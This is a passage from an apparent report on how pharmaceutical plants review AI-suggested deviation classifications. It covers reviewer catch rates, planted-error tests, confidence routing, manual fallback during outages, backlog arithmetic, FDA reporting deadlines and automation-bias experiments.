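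The catch rate may also change when the AI error rate does. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5% and the specialists, finding fewer mistakes, check less carefully. If their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, 24.75 errors enter the record, about the same as before.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses search theory to model a reviewer who knows the AI system's error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from a missed error. As the AI system improves, this reviewer checks less and lets errors through at the same rate, until the system is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Up to that point, a better AI system makes the work faster but not more accurate. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer checking briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine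 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was accurate. The experiment involved no people, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how much less human reviewers would check.

### Measuring the catch rate

The plant knows N and can estimate e by auditing a sample of suggestions in depth. It can't measure the catch rate from its daily work, because the log looks the same whether a specialist accepts a wrong suggestion or a correct one. To measure the catch rate, it needs the planted errors that Drapeau suggests.

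If reviewers correct 70 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. In the invented case, that means between 20.5 and 29.5 errors per 1,000 items, so even the upper end is just below the 30 errors of the manual process. A test in which reviewers correct 14 of 20 would be inconclusive, because the interval runs from 48% to 85% and includes catch rates that would make the record worse.

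The test should also contain correct suggestions, because the plant can't measure f without them. One hundred is too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers spoil one of 100 correct suggestions, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, and at 5.4% they would spoil 51 of the 950 correct items. The review outcomes in Lonkar's framework suit such a test: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else.

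Several details can distort the result:

- **The mix of errors.** If every planted error is a wrong number, the test measures how well reviewers catch wrong numbers. Some should be omissions, such as a missing second batch.
- **The answer key.** Ahuja found that one of his own keys was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. All his automatic checks had passed, and he noticed only because a result looked implausible.
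- **What counts as a catch.** In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, although they disagreed with the wrong ones far more. For a quality record, noticing an error counts only if the entry changes.
- **Awareness.** Specialists who know they are sitting a test will read more carefully than usual. Mixing the items into the normal queue avoids this, but then the quality unit needs an approved protocol and a hidden marker so that it can withdraw every false report before it becomes an entry.

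Visual inspection of injectable medicines is a closer GMP precedent for such tests than sterile filling. Firms must inspect every container for particles and other defects. The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes drug standards, calls this process probabilistic in *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, because the chance of detection depends on factors such as the particle's size, shape and colour. The trade article *USP Chapter &lt;1790&gt; Visual Inspection of Injections published* reported that a draft of the chapter covered sets of test containers, the qualification and requalification of inspectors, and tests of their detection rates. Another trade article, *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals*, notes that firms have to validate the inspection and that a higher detection rate brings more false rejects. Vial inspectors therefore face the same trade-off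 between d and f as reviewers of text.

A glass splinter looks much the same every year, though, while text reviewers need the retesting that Drapeau recommends after each model change.

### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer also catches 70% of errors and spoils 1% of correct items, the number of errors falls from 24.5 to 17.1. The second reviewer misses 7.4 of the 24.5 errors in the first reviewer's output and spoils 9.8 correct items.

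This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. In practice, the errors the first reviewer missed are probably hard to see, and the second may miss them for the same reason. Both may read the same draft, see the same selected evidence and have had the same training. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the total rises to 29.4, because the second review spoils more items than it corrects. With these figures, the second reviewer must catch at least 40% of the errors the first one missed to do any good.

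*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) has some data on errors that several reviewers all miss, though its reviewers were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several systems look for them. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so their misses only partly overlapped. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't count false alarms, so pooling the systems may also have produced many more of them for a person to sort out.

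A second reviewer is more useful if they work differently from the first. They might use the log to classify the deviation without seeing the AI suggestion, or only search for missing batches. A second AI system can help in the same way but can't replace the person. *Paper Pilot* (2026), on tools for writing scientific manuscripts, points out that if one model approves another's writing, the work may look reviewed although no person has taken responsibility for it.

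### Patterns that item-by-item review misses

Some errors can't be seen in any single item. Three small humidity excursions in three weeks may each look minor, and a reviewer who sees them separately will accept a "minor" rating each time. Under WHO's guidance, the recurrence would be major.

*SAGE* (2026), a system that turns company guidelines into individual rules, shows how many such errors can build up. It extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. An automated judge reviewed them one at a time, approved 71.4% and sent the rest to people. A separate check then compared the rules with each other and found 117 duplicates, 84 of which the judge had already approved. A person reading one rule at a time would have had no better way of noticing that the same rule had appeared 500 items earlier.

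Trend checks examine the distribution of decisions. Suppose 15% of deviations across the company are major, and one site has reported 40 deviations, none of them major. If that site were like the others, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time (0.85^40). There may be a good explanation, but someone should look at the 40 reports. A check like this could have exposed Bhandari's one-site classifier long before a periodic review did. The plant can also track how often each reviewer rejects suggestions and why. If rejections fall from 5% to 0.5% in a month when the model didn't change, the reviewers have probably changed how they review.

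Sampling also checks single items, but in more depth. A senior specialist takes, say, 50 accepted deviations each month and classifies them from the original evidence. This estimates how many errors pass review under normal conditions, without planting any. Inspection of injectables has all of these layers. Slides by the inspection specialist John Shabushnig (2022), hosted by the FDA, show 100% inspection followed by acceptance sampling and testing of the accepted units, with a separate step to analyse and trend the rejects.

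### Whether checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that review of general-purpose AI can work even in principle, which would limit how far a plant can raise the catch rate with better screens and training. Their paper is a preprint about policing that hadn't been peer reviewed, but the argument applies wherever a language model drafts an analysis.

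With a narrow tool, they say, the person and the machine do different jobs. The tool produces a score with a known error rate, and the person weighs it against information the tool doesn't have. A general-purpose model does the person's job and returns a fluent analysis much like the one the person would have written. To find an error in it, reviewers must either already know the right analysis, which makes the draft redundant, or work it out themselves, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A firm can therefore save time only to the extent that it relaxes its oversight.

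The review step depends largely on whether checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, which varies by task. For the coating deviation, a reviewer can check that the pellets spent 22 minutes at 49 °C by looking at the log. Checking the severity class takes about as long as choosing it, although both are quick if the procedure has a clear decision tree. Checking that a worn seal was the root cause may take days, because the reviewer has to consider what else could have made the valve stick. Refuting a proposed cause is sometimes quicker, because a single contrary fact can be enough. For example, inconsistent results from the same ingredient lots counted against Glenmark's explanation. Confirming that nobody has overlooked a better explanation takes more work.

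Checking takes little effort when the task is extracting data from medical studies. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two processes within six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one process, people extracted the data themselves, and in the other, a language model extracted the data and a person verified it. The verified AI data was wrong in 9.0% of cases and the human data in 11.0%, with major errors in 2.5% and 2.7% respectively. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If Relins and Birks were right about all tasks, saving that much time should have reduced accuracy, but the error rate was no higher than with human extraction.

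Smaller studies provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers were faster with AI (83 seconds per extraction, compared with 114 without) and more accurate (0.85 compared with 0.80). A randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, measured 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every extracted item was correct in both arms, but there were only 20 items.

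The time savings shrink on harder tasks, such as finding missed items or checking and repairing whole pieces of professional work. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, missed items were the most common error in both processes, and finding one means reading the whole source, which is most of the original work. OpenAI announced that its models could complete the tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that in the benchmark's own paper, the speed-up from GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

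*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far software can check the result. In its model, the human effort spent on standard reports still grows in proportion to their number, because they are routine to write but hard to check automatically. Deviation reports mostly belong in this group.

Relins and Birks also treat review as all or nothing, but a reviewer can stop partway. Lijo's model assumes that the chance of finding an error rises steeply at first and then levels off. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, six minutes of checking catches 70% of errors and 15 minutes catches 95%. Either check still saves a lot of time on a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. For a task that takes 15 minutes by hand, catching 95% of errors takes as long as doing the task.

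These times come from a formula, and real checking may not follow such a smooth curve. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a model in which early checks find the conspicuous errors, and going deeper requires an independent recalculation or another expert. If that is right, the objection becomes stronger as the required catch rate rises, which is a problem for critical deviations.

The objection therefore holds for root-cause analysis and completeness, but not for facts that a reviewer can trace to a source. At the capsule plant, it would make sense to let the AI system draft descriptions and suggest severity classes. For the root cause, the investigator could write down a theory first and then use the AI system to suggest other possible causes.

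### Reviewing everything or routing by confidence

A plant could also save time by reviewing fewer items. With confidence routing, the software sends only suggestions with low confidence scores to a person and accepts the rest automatically. The plant first decides what error rate it will tolerate among the accepted items, for example 1%. It then runs the AI system on past cases with known answers and sets the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate under that limit.

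*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses a statistical procedure to choose such a threshold for invoices and order forms, so that the limit holds with a stated probability. Like conformal prediction, the procedure can be trusted only while new cases resemble the old ones. Staying within the limit may also mean accepting very little of the model's output. On one set of receipts in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), only 49% of the fields that a language model filled in were correct.

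Suppose the plant reviews only the 300 of its 1,000 suggestions with the lowest confidence, and reviewers again catch 70% of errors and spoil 1% of items.

| Approach | Items reviewed | Wrong suggestions among them | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 24.5 |
| Route by a useful confidence score | 300 | 40 | 24.6 |
| Route by a worthless confidence score | 300 | 15 | about 42 |

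If 40 of the 50 errors are among the 300 suggestions sent for review, routing saves 700 reviews with almost no loss of accuracy. The other ten errors pass unreviewed, but reviewers also have fewer correct suggestions to change by mistake. If the confidence score is unrelated to correctness, the 300 contain only 15 errors, and the result is much less accurate than the manual process.

In Ahuja's tests, when the AI system gave no confidence score, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of the output to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the system had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share to check fell to 49%, and the 1% limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. For summaries of long documents, though, the confidence score was barely better than chance at separating correct from incorrect statements. The study is by one independent researcher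 and partly uses synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. He expects worse results in practice.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much of a system's work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

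Accuracy claims for routing also need checking. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports 73.3% accuracy across all extracted fields, and 99.1% on the 80% that remained after the least certain 20% were sent to people. Those numbers can't describe the same set of fields, because 99.1% accuracy on 80% of the fields would mean that at least 79% of all fields were correct. A plant that gets such a figure from a vendor should ask for the underlying counts.

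For quality records, skipping the review may not be an option. The quality unit must still approve whatever the law requires it to, and draft Annex 22 may require reviewers to check every output. Lijo's model also shows how much evidence would justify stopping the review. If finding an error takes five minutes on average and a missed one adds ten hours of work, checking takes more time than it saves once the AI error rate is below 0.85%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes 352 audited drafts without an error. If a missed error adds 100 hours, it takes about 3,600 error-free drafts.

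Confidence is more useful for deciding how closely to review. A specialist could use the log to classify a low-confidence deviation before opening the suggestion, and give a high-confidence one a shorter check against the evidence. The plant can also choose which parts of an item to check most closely. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judgement on three well-chosen aspects out of ten, with AI ratings for all ten, predicted reviewers' scores for conference papers almost as well as human judgement on all ten. The best aspects to choose were those that mattered for the outcome and where the AI ratings didn't track the human ones. A language model had extracted the human judgements from old reviews, so the result is optimistic. At the capsule plant, the equivalent would be to check the duration, the affected batches and the severity class every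 time, and the wording only occasionally.

Even a better threshold won't send reviewers the errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in the US food assistance programme and separates errors that the AI can detect from those it can't. Even when the AI caught every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, compared with 27 if unflagged cases also got ordinary review.

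The plant therefore also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence items in depth. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), researchers used a language model to extract information from clinical trial protocols. People confirmed 87% of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items in a random sample. However, 24 correct items out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of almost 12%. The capsule plant's accepted pile of 700 contains ten errors, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 21% chance of missing all of them.

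## How the manual path works and how fast work piles up

When the AI system gives the capsule plant no suggestions, or the plant has stopped trusting them, the plant's specialists must classify deviations as they did before they had the tool. The 2011 Annex 11 says firms should have such an alternative but doesn't describe one. Data protection and financial regulators go into more detail. Their rules don't bind a medicines plant, but they suggest what a written plan should contain.

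### Declaring the switch

When a suggestion fails to appear, a specialist can't tell whether the service is slow or down. Some of the team will wait while others start classifying by hand, so some deviations may have two classes when the service returns.

The plant can avoid this by setting a trigger in advance, such as no suggestion within 30 minutes or two failed test requests in a row. Automatic test requests also reveal an outage at night, when nobody is submitting reports. Similarly, under clause 8.1 of the draft revision of Annex 11, PIC/S would require an alarm wherever staff rely on a system to tell them about an event they must act on.

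One named person, with a deputy on every shift, then declares the switch and records the time. *Business continuity management*, advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests that firms document each person's role and have senior staff authorise the plan. At the capsule plant, the person declaring the switch should come from the quality unit rather than IT, because the quality unit knows which deviations can wait until the server is back.

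### Classifying without a suggestion

In the hold-and-release design, the severity field stays empty until a specialist signs, so the same form can be used without the AI if the software allows it. Some forms might not open the approval screen until there is a suggestion to accept or reject, and the plant will find this out only by testing the form with the AI disconnected. The form should also offer "no suggestion, AI unavailable" as an entry, to record why the suggestion is missing.

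The specialist still needs the machine log, the severity procedure and the earlier deviations. The earlier deviations are the easiest to lose access to. Because recurrence can turn a minor deviation into a major one, a specialist who can't find the previous cases may follow the decision tree correctly and still choose the wrong class. If staff have come to rely on the AI system to search old files, the plant needs an ordinary search by machine, product and date, or a regularly exported list.

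Staff also need the authority to decide. A specialist whose software account only permits accepting or editing suggestions can't create a classification, and the administrator who could change that may be off shift. The plant should set up the necessary permissions in advance and train someone on each shift to use them. The approver must still be someone other than the investigator, so a night shift with one qualified person can classify a deviation and contain the problem but can't close the file.

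### Marking the records and bringing the AI back

Each record made during the outage should carry a mark that links it to the outage and shows that a person classified it unaided. The plant can then find these records, check a sample, and exclude them from its statistics on how often reviewers reject suggestions. Banks and other financial firms in the EU have a similar duty under *Article 11, Response And Recovery, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* to keep accessible records of what they did before and during a disruption once they activate their continuity plans. The outage also needs its own record, because firms should report and assess every computer incident under the European Commission's 2011 Annex 11.

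The riskiest moment may be when the AI comes back. Suppose a specialist classified the overheated pellets as "major" on Tuesday. On Thursday the service returns, works through the waiting requests and classifies the same deviation as "minor". If the software keeps whichever value arrived last, the wrong class replaces the right one. In financial regulation, DORA's article on restoring systems, reproduced by Springlex (2022), sets a general requirement that resuming operations must not jeopardise the integrity of data.

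For the capsule plant, reconciliation could go like this:

1. Someone checks that the model is the version the plant tested and runs it on a few old deviations with known classes.
2. The named person declares the outage over. New reports go to the AI system again.
3. The software cancels every request left over from the outage for a deviation that a specialist has already classified.
4. The AI system classifies those deviations separately, and the software lists the ones where its class differs from the signed one.
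5. A senior specialist examines each difference against the evidence, without being told which class came from the AI.
6. If the signed class was wrong, a person changes it, with a reason in the audit trail. Otherwise it stands.

The comparison is worth the effort because it can expose mistakes by tired staff as well as by the model. It won't expose mistakes they share, so the senior specialist should also check a few deviations on which they agreed.

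### When the record system fails, or nobody trusts the AI

The steps so far suit an outage of the AI alone. Two other failures need a different response.

| Failure | How the plant finds out | What staff use | Main work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is down | Test requests fail | The normal form, with no suggestion | Compare manual classes with the AI's |
| The whole record system is down | Nobody can log in | Paper forms and printed procedures | Copy the paper records into the system |
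| The AI runs but the plant no longer trusts it | Monitoring or a periodic review | The normal form, with suggestions hidden | Recheck what reviewers accepted earlier |

If the whole record system is down, specialists need numbered paper forms, a printed decision tree and a list of open deviations stored outside the failed network. Once the system is back, someone has to type in the decisions, which can introduce errors. Annex 11's second check on hand-typed data applies to these entries, and under the draft revision the software should also, where applicable, warn the user about implausible values. Under the draft, audit trails should also record data when events happen. If a decision made on Monday is typed in on Thursday, the log will show Thursday's time, so the entry should also give the original time and refer to the signed paper, which the plant keeps.

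Losing trust in the tool is harder to handle because nothing has visibly stopped. A vendor may have changed the model without notice, or the incoming deviations may no longer resemble the ones used to test it. Bhandari's client, whose tool underrated deviations at a packaging site, found the problem only after comparing a few months of results. Someone must have the authority to turn such a tool off while it still appears to work. The software should then hide its suggestions, because a specialist who can still see "minor" on the screen isn't classifying unaided.

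The plant must also recheck the suggestions its reviewers accepted while the tool was wrong, so it has to redo finished work as well as catch up on work left undone, as it would after an ordinary outage.

### How the backlog grows

Two formulas describe how much work an outage leaves behind:

**backlog = (arrivals − manual capacity) × days**

**clearing time = backlog ÷ (normal capacity − arrivals)**

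In an invented example, one team at a company classifies the deviations and complaints from several plants. It receives 40 records per working day and can handle 50 with the AI and 25 without it.

During an outage the backlog grows by 15 records a day, so a five-day outage leaves 75 records. Once the AI returns, the team can handle ten more records a day than arrive and clears the backlog in 7.5 working days. An outage of 13 working days leaves 195 records, which take 19.5 working days to clear. The team is back to normal 32.5 working days, or about six and a half weeks, after the AI failed.

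In this company, each day of outage takes one and a half days to catch up on. The ratio depends as much on the team's normal spare capacity as on manual speed. If the team could handle only 45 records a day with the AI, the same 75 records would take 15 days to clear.

The formulas assume that manual work starts at once. If the team waits a full day for the service to come back before declaring the switch, it completes 25 fewer records by hand, and a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 100 records instead of 75. Paper records also add work because they must be typed in and checked. If this takes a fifth as long per record as normal work with the AI, the 125 records completed by hand in five days add the equivalent of 25 more records to the backlog. Either the late start or the paper entry alone raises the clearing time from 7.5 to 10 days.

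### What happens after staff cuts

A team that receives 40 records a day may be able to classify only 25 by hand because the company cut staff after buying the AI. Suppose each specialist classifies 2.5 records a day by hand and five with the AI. Before it had the AI, the company employed 18 specialists, who could classify 45 records a day, enough to cover all 40. It then cut the team to ten, because ten people with the AI can classify 50 a day. Without the AI, those ten can classify only 25.

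| Specialists | Records a day by hand | Records a day with AI | Backlog after five days without AI | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 35 | 70 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 45 | 87.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 40 | 100 | never |

The last few staff cuts cause most of the harm. On an ordinary day, a team of nine keeps up as well as a team of ten, but after an outage it takes more than twice as long to recover. A team of eight never recovers without overtime or outside help. A company that counts only the hours saved on ordinary days won't see this harm until the tool fails.

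The table also assumes that the remaining specialists still work by hand as fast as they did before the tool, which may not be true after years of only reviewing.

Staff numbers also limit how the company can respond when it no longer trusts the AI. Suppose the tool is wrong only for one packaging site, which sends eight of the 40 records. Handling those eight by hand takes 3.2 specialists, and handling the other 32 with the AI takes 6.4. The total is 9.6 of the ten specialists, so no backlog forms if the company can turn the tool off for that site alone.

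Rechecking three months of past records from that site, about 480, would take nearly two years, because the remaining 0.4 of a specialist's time is enough to reclassify only one a day. The company would have to hire help or start with the records that matter most, such as those rated low for batches already on sale.

### Records that can't wait

US law sets deadlines for reporting certain problems to the FDA. The shortest is in the eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* (21 CFR 314.81), which gives the company that holds a drug's approval three working days to send a field alert report after learning of certain problems with a product it has already distributed. These problems include a label mix-up, bacterial contamination, and a batch that fails its specification. Nothing in the rule extends the deadline when a firm's software is down.

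Under the FDA's *Field Alert Report Submission Questions and Answers* (2021), if the information arrives on a Friday, Friday is day 0 and the report is due by close of business on Wednesday, unless a federal holiday falls in between. The count starts when the firm receives the information, even if it hasn't confirmed the problem. If a contract laboratory finds a sterility failure, day 0 is the day the laboratory learns of it. The firm should evaluate every complaint within the same three working days to see whether it needs a report.

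A slow manual path creates extra reports for some test results. A firm doesn't have to report a failing stability result on a batch already on sale if it can show within three working days that the laboratory made a mistake. If the investigation is still waiting in a queue by then, the firm has to file the report anyway.

The overheated pellets are still in quarantine, so the deviation doesn't start this clock. The clock would start if the investigator found that the valve had also stuck in March, and capsules from the March batch, by now in pharmacies, failed a dissolution test.

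Missing the deadline violates the regulation and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the FDA. The firm must still send the report, and inspectors may cite the failure.

Other reports allow more time, but their clocks start at different points:

- **Serious adverse reactions to a marketed drug.** If a reaction is also unexpected, meaning that the product's labelling doesn't already describe it, the firm must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, under the eCFR's text of 21 CFR 314.80.
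- **Serious risks in clinical trials.** The limit is also 15 calendar days, but the eCFR's text of 21 CFR 312.32 counts from the day the sponsor determines that the information qualifies. An unread report hasn't started that clock, though a sponsor would struggle to defend leaving it unread.
- **Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices.** Manufacturers have 30 calendar days from becoming aware, under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (21 CFR 803.50). The eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* counts a manufacturer as aware as soon as any employee is. If a nurse tells a sales representative about a faulty pump, the clock is running while the complaint waits for an AI system to sort it.
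- **Urgent device problems.** The limit is five working days if an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. According to CustomsMobile's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, a copy of 21 CFR 803.53, a firm may learn of this need through trend analysis. If the AI system does the trend analysis, an outage removes one way of noticing the problem.

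### The longest tolerable outage

These deadlines set a limit on the outage if the team works through its queue in order of arrival. A complaint that arrives t days into an outage finds 15t records ahead of it. At 25 records a day, it waits 0.6t days before anyone opens it. More generally, the longest outage that leaves every record enough time is:

**tolerable outage = permitted wait × manual capacity ÷ (arrivals − manual capacity)**

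The permitted wait is the deadline minus the time needed to assess the record and file the report. The assessment and filing times below are invented, and each calendar deadline is converted to the fewest working days it can contain, ignoring holidays.

| Report | Working days allowed | Needed to assess and file | Permitted wait | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field alert | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 working days |
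| Urgent device report | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 working days |
| Serious, unexpected reaction | 10 | 2 | 8 | 13.3 working days |
| Other device report | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 working days |

With a team of eight, the limit for field alerts falls from 3.3 days to two.

Complaints can still miss their deadlines after the AI comes back. After 13 days without it, a new complaint joins a queue of 195 records. The team clears 50 a day, so the complaint waits 3.9 working days and passes its three-day deadline before anyone reads it. The team needs another 9.5 days of catching up to bring the wait down to two days.

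A company can avoid most of this by putting urgent records first. One specialist spends five minutes on each record the day it arrives and moves any with a possible legal deadline to the front of the queue. Screening 40 records takes three hours and 20 minutes, and a full manual classification takes about three hours, so the team classifies roughly one fewer record a day. After a five-day outage, the backlog is about 81 records instead of 75.

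The other records then wait longer. If ten of the 40 daily records go to the front, only 15 of the remaining 30 can be reviewed each day, so a deviation that arrives 13 days into the outage would wait another 13 if the outage continued. Its batch may stay in quarantine the whole time. If the delay cuts the supply of a medicine for a serious condition, the firm may also have to notify the FDA. The eCFR requires notice within five business days for an interruption in manufacturing that the firm couldn't foresee. Whether a queue in the quality unit counts as such an interruption would depend on how much supply falls.

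Firms can meet these deadlines before they finish an investigation. The FDA accepts a first field alert that contains whatever is known about the problem, and recommends follow-up reports. The firm may give the first alert by telephone, so it can report even when its computers are down. Under 21 CFR 803.52, device manufacturers report what they know or can reasonably find out. Firms normally have to report serious drug reactions electronically, so a firm whose network has failed needs another way to send those reports.

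### A second model or an older version

If a second AI model could take over, the team would keep handling 50 records a day and no backlog would form. This can work, but the company has to treat the second model as a separate tool, because one model's test results don't show that another model works. Under the draft Annex 22, a company should also justify any decision not to retest after a change.

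The second test takes less work than the first because the company can reuse the same 300 critical deviations if it can show that neither model was trained on them. The draft requires test cases to be independent of a model's training data and firms to record when and how often they use them. The company also needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate with each model, because a reviewer who has learned to look for wrong durations may not notice when the second model leaves out batches.

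An older version of the same model may be out of date as a fallback, even though it has already passed testing, because it was tested under the procedures and on the data of its time. If the company has since revised its severity procedure or added a packaging site, the old version may suggest classes under rules that no longer apply. The draft Annex 22 counts a change to the surrounding process as a reason to consider retesting, so keeping an old version ready means retesting it whenever the procedure changes.

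Either substitute can also fail along with the original. Two models from one vendor may share a data centre, and models from different vendors still depend on the company's own network and search index. If the company has lost trust in its tool because deviations from a new site differ from its training records, a second model trained on the same records will probably make the same mistakes.

A tested second model can reduce how often staff have to use the manual path. Switching to an untested one during an outage is worse than having no AI, because staff notice a missing suggestion but may not notice a wrong one.

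### What a drill should measure

The figure of 25 records a day in the worked case is invented, and a company that has never turned its AI off is guessing at its own figure. It should measure the figure with a drill in which whoever is on shift works the normal queue for a full day without the AI.

The company should count completed records first. If staff complete 20 in the drill instead of 25, a 13-day outage would leave a backlog of 260 records that would take 26 days to clear. The company should also measure the time between the simulated failure and the first manual classification, since every hour of delay adds to the backlog, and list the documents that staff couldn't find.

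The quality unit can test the screening by planting a complaint that needs a field alert and recording how long someone takes to notice it. The planted complaint should have the same safeguards as the planted errors in the review step. When the day ends, the company should bring the AI back and check that every manual record has its mark and that no signed class has changed.

A single drill is too small to measure accuracy well. If a senior specialist rechecks the 25 records and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%. Four drills without a mistake would lower that upper limit to about 3%, the manual error rate in the earlier invented case. The company should therefore pool results across drills, and rotate the staff so that the results don't come only from its two best specialists.

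One day without the AI leaves this company with a backlog of 15 records, which it clears in a day and a half. Four one-day drills a year therefore add 60 records to the backlog in total, about a day and a half of arrivals. The company can hold some drills on quiet days, but at least one should fall on a busy day or a night shift, and at least one should rehearse turning the tool off for a single site.

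## Experiments on people checking AI suggestions

The worked example of the review step assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the AI system's errors, and the plant broke even at 59%. Researchers have measured how many errors people catch, usually by giving them AI advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases. In two studies, doctors caught about a third of the errors.

These experiments measure automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They attributed the bias to attention, saying that people under a heavy mental load are especially likely to skip their own check. The bias leads reviewers to accept false statements and to overlook things the machine did not flag (omission errors). Most of the experiments below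 test whether people accept false statements.

### How often wrong suggestions pass

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists got 79.7% of mammograms right when the suggested rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

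Language models have a similar effect. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers, according to the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*

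The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups received correct advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may be even larger.

Physicians also accept AI errors that researchers did not insert deliberately. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a language model that looks up medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

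In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians got 48 of those 92 right when they first worked alone, then 31 after seeing CORA's answer. That is a catch rate of 34%, with an interval of roughly 25% to 44%, assuming the decisions are independent.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

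*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check a figure against its source, much as a specialist checks a draft against the machine log. The 2,784 online workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the seven values that counted towards the results, four were wrong. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

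| Study | Task | Wrong suggestions | Right answers when the suggestion was correct | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | 12 of 40 | 80–82% | 20–46% |
| Trial in Pakistan | Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 | 85% | 73% (average of all six cases) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Skin disease questions | 92 of 736 | 90% | 34% |
| Biro and colleagues | Editing replies to patients | 4 of 18 | – | 33% |
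| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures in tables | 4 of 7 | – | 31–82%, by type of error |

Of the three experiments with doctors' diagnoses or ratings, only the one by Chanda and colleagues also recorded the same people's answers without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counts any answer that matches the wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. In Chanda's study, the physicians lost 17 of their 48 correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong. They would have made the other 44 errors anyway.

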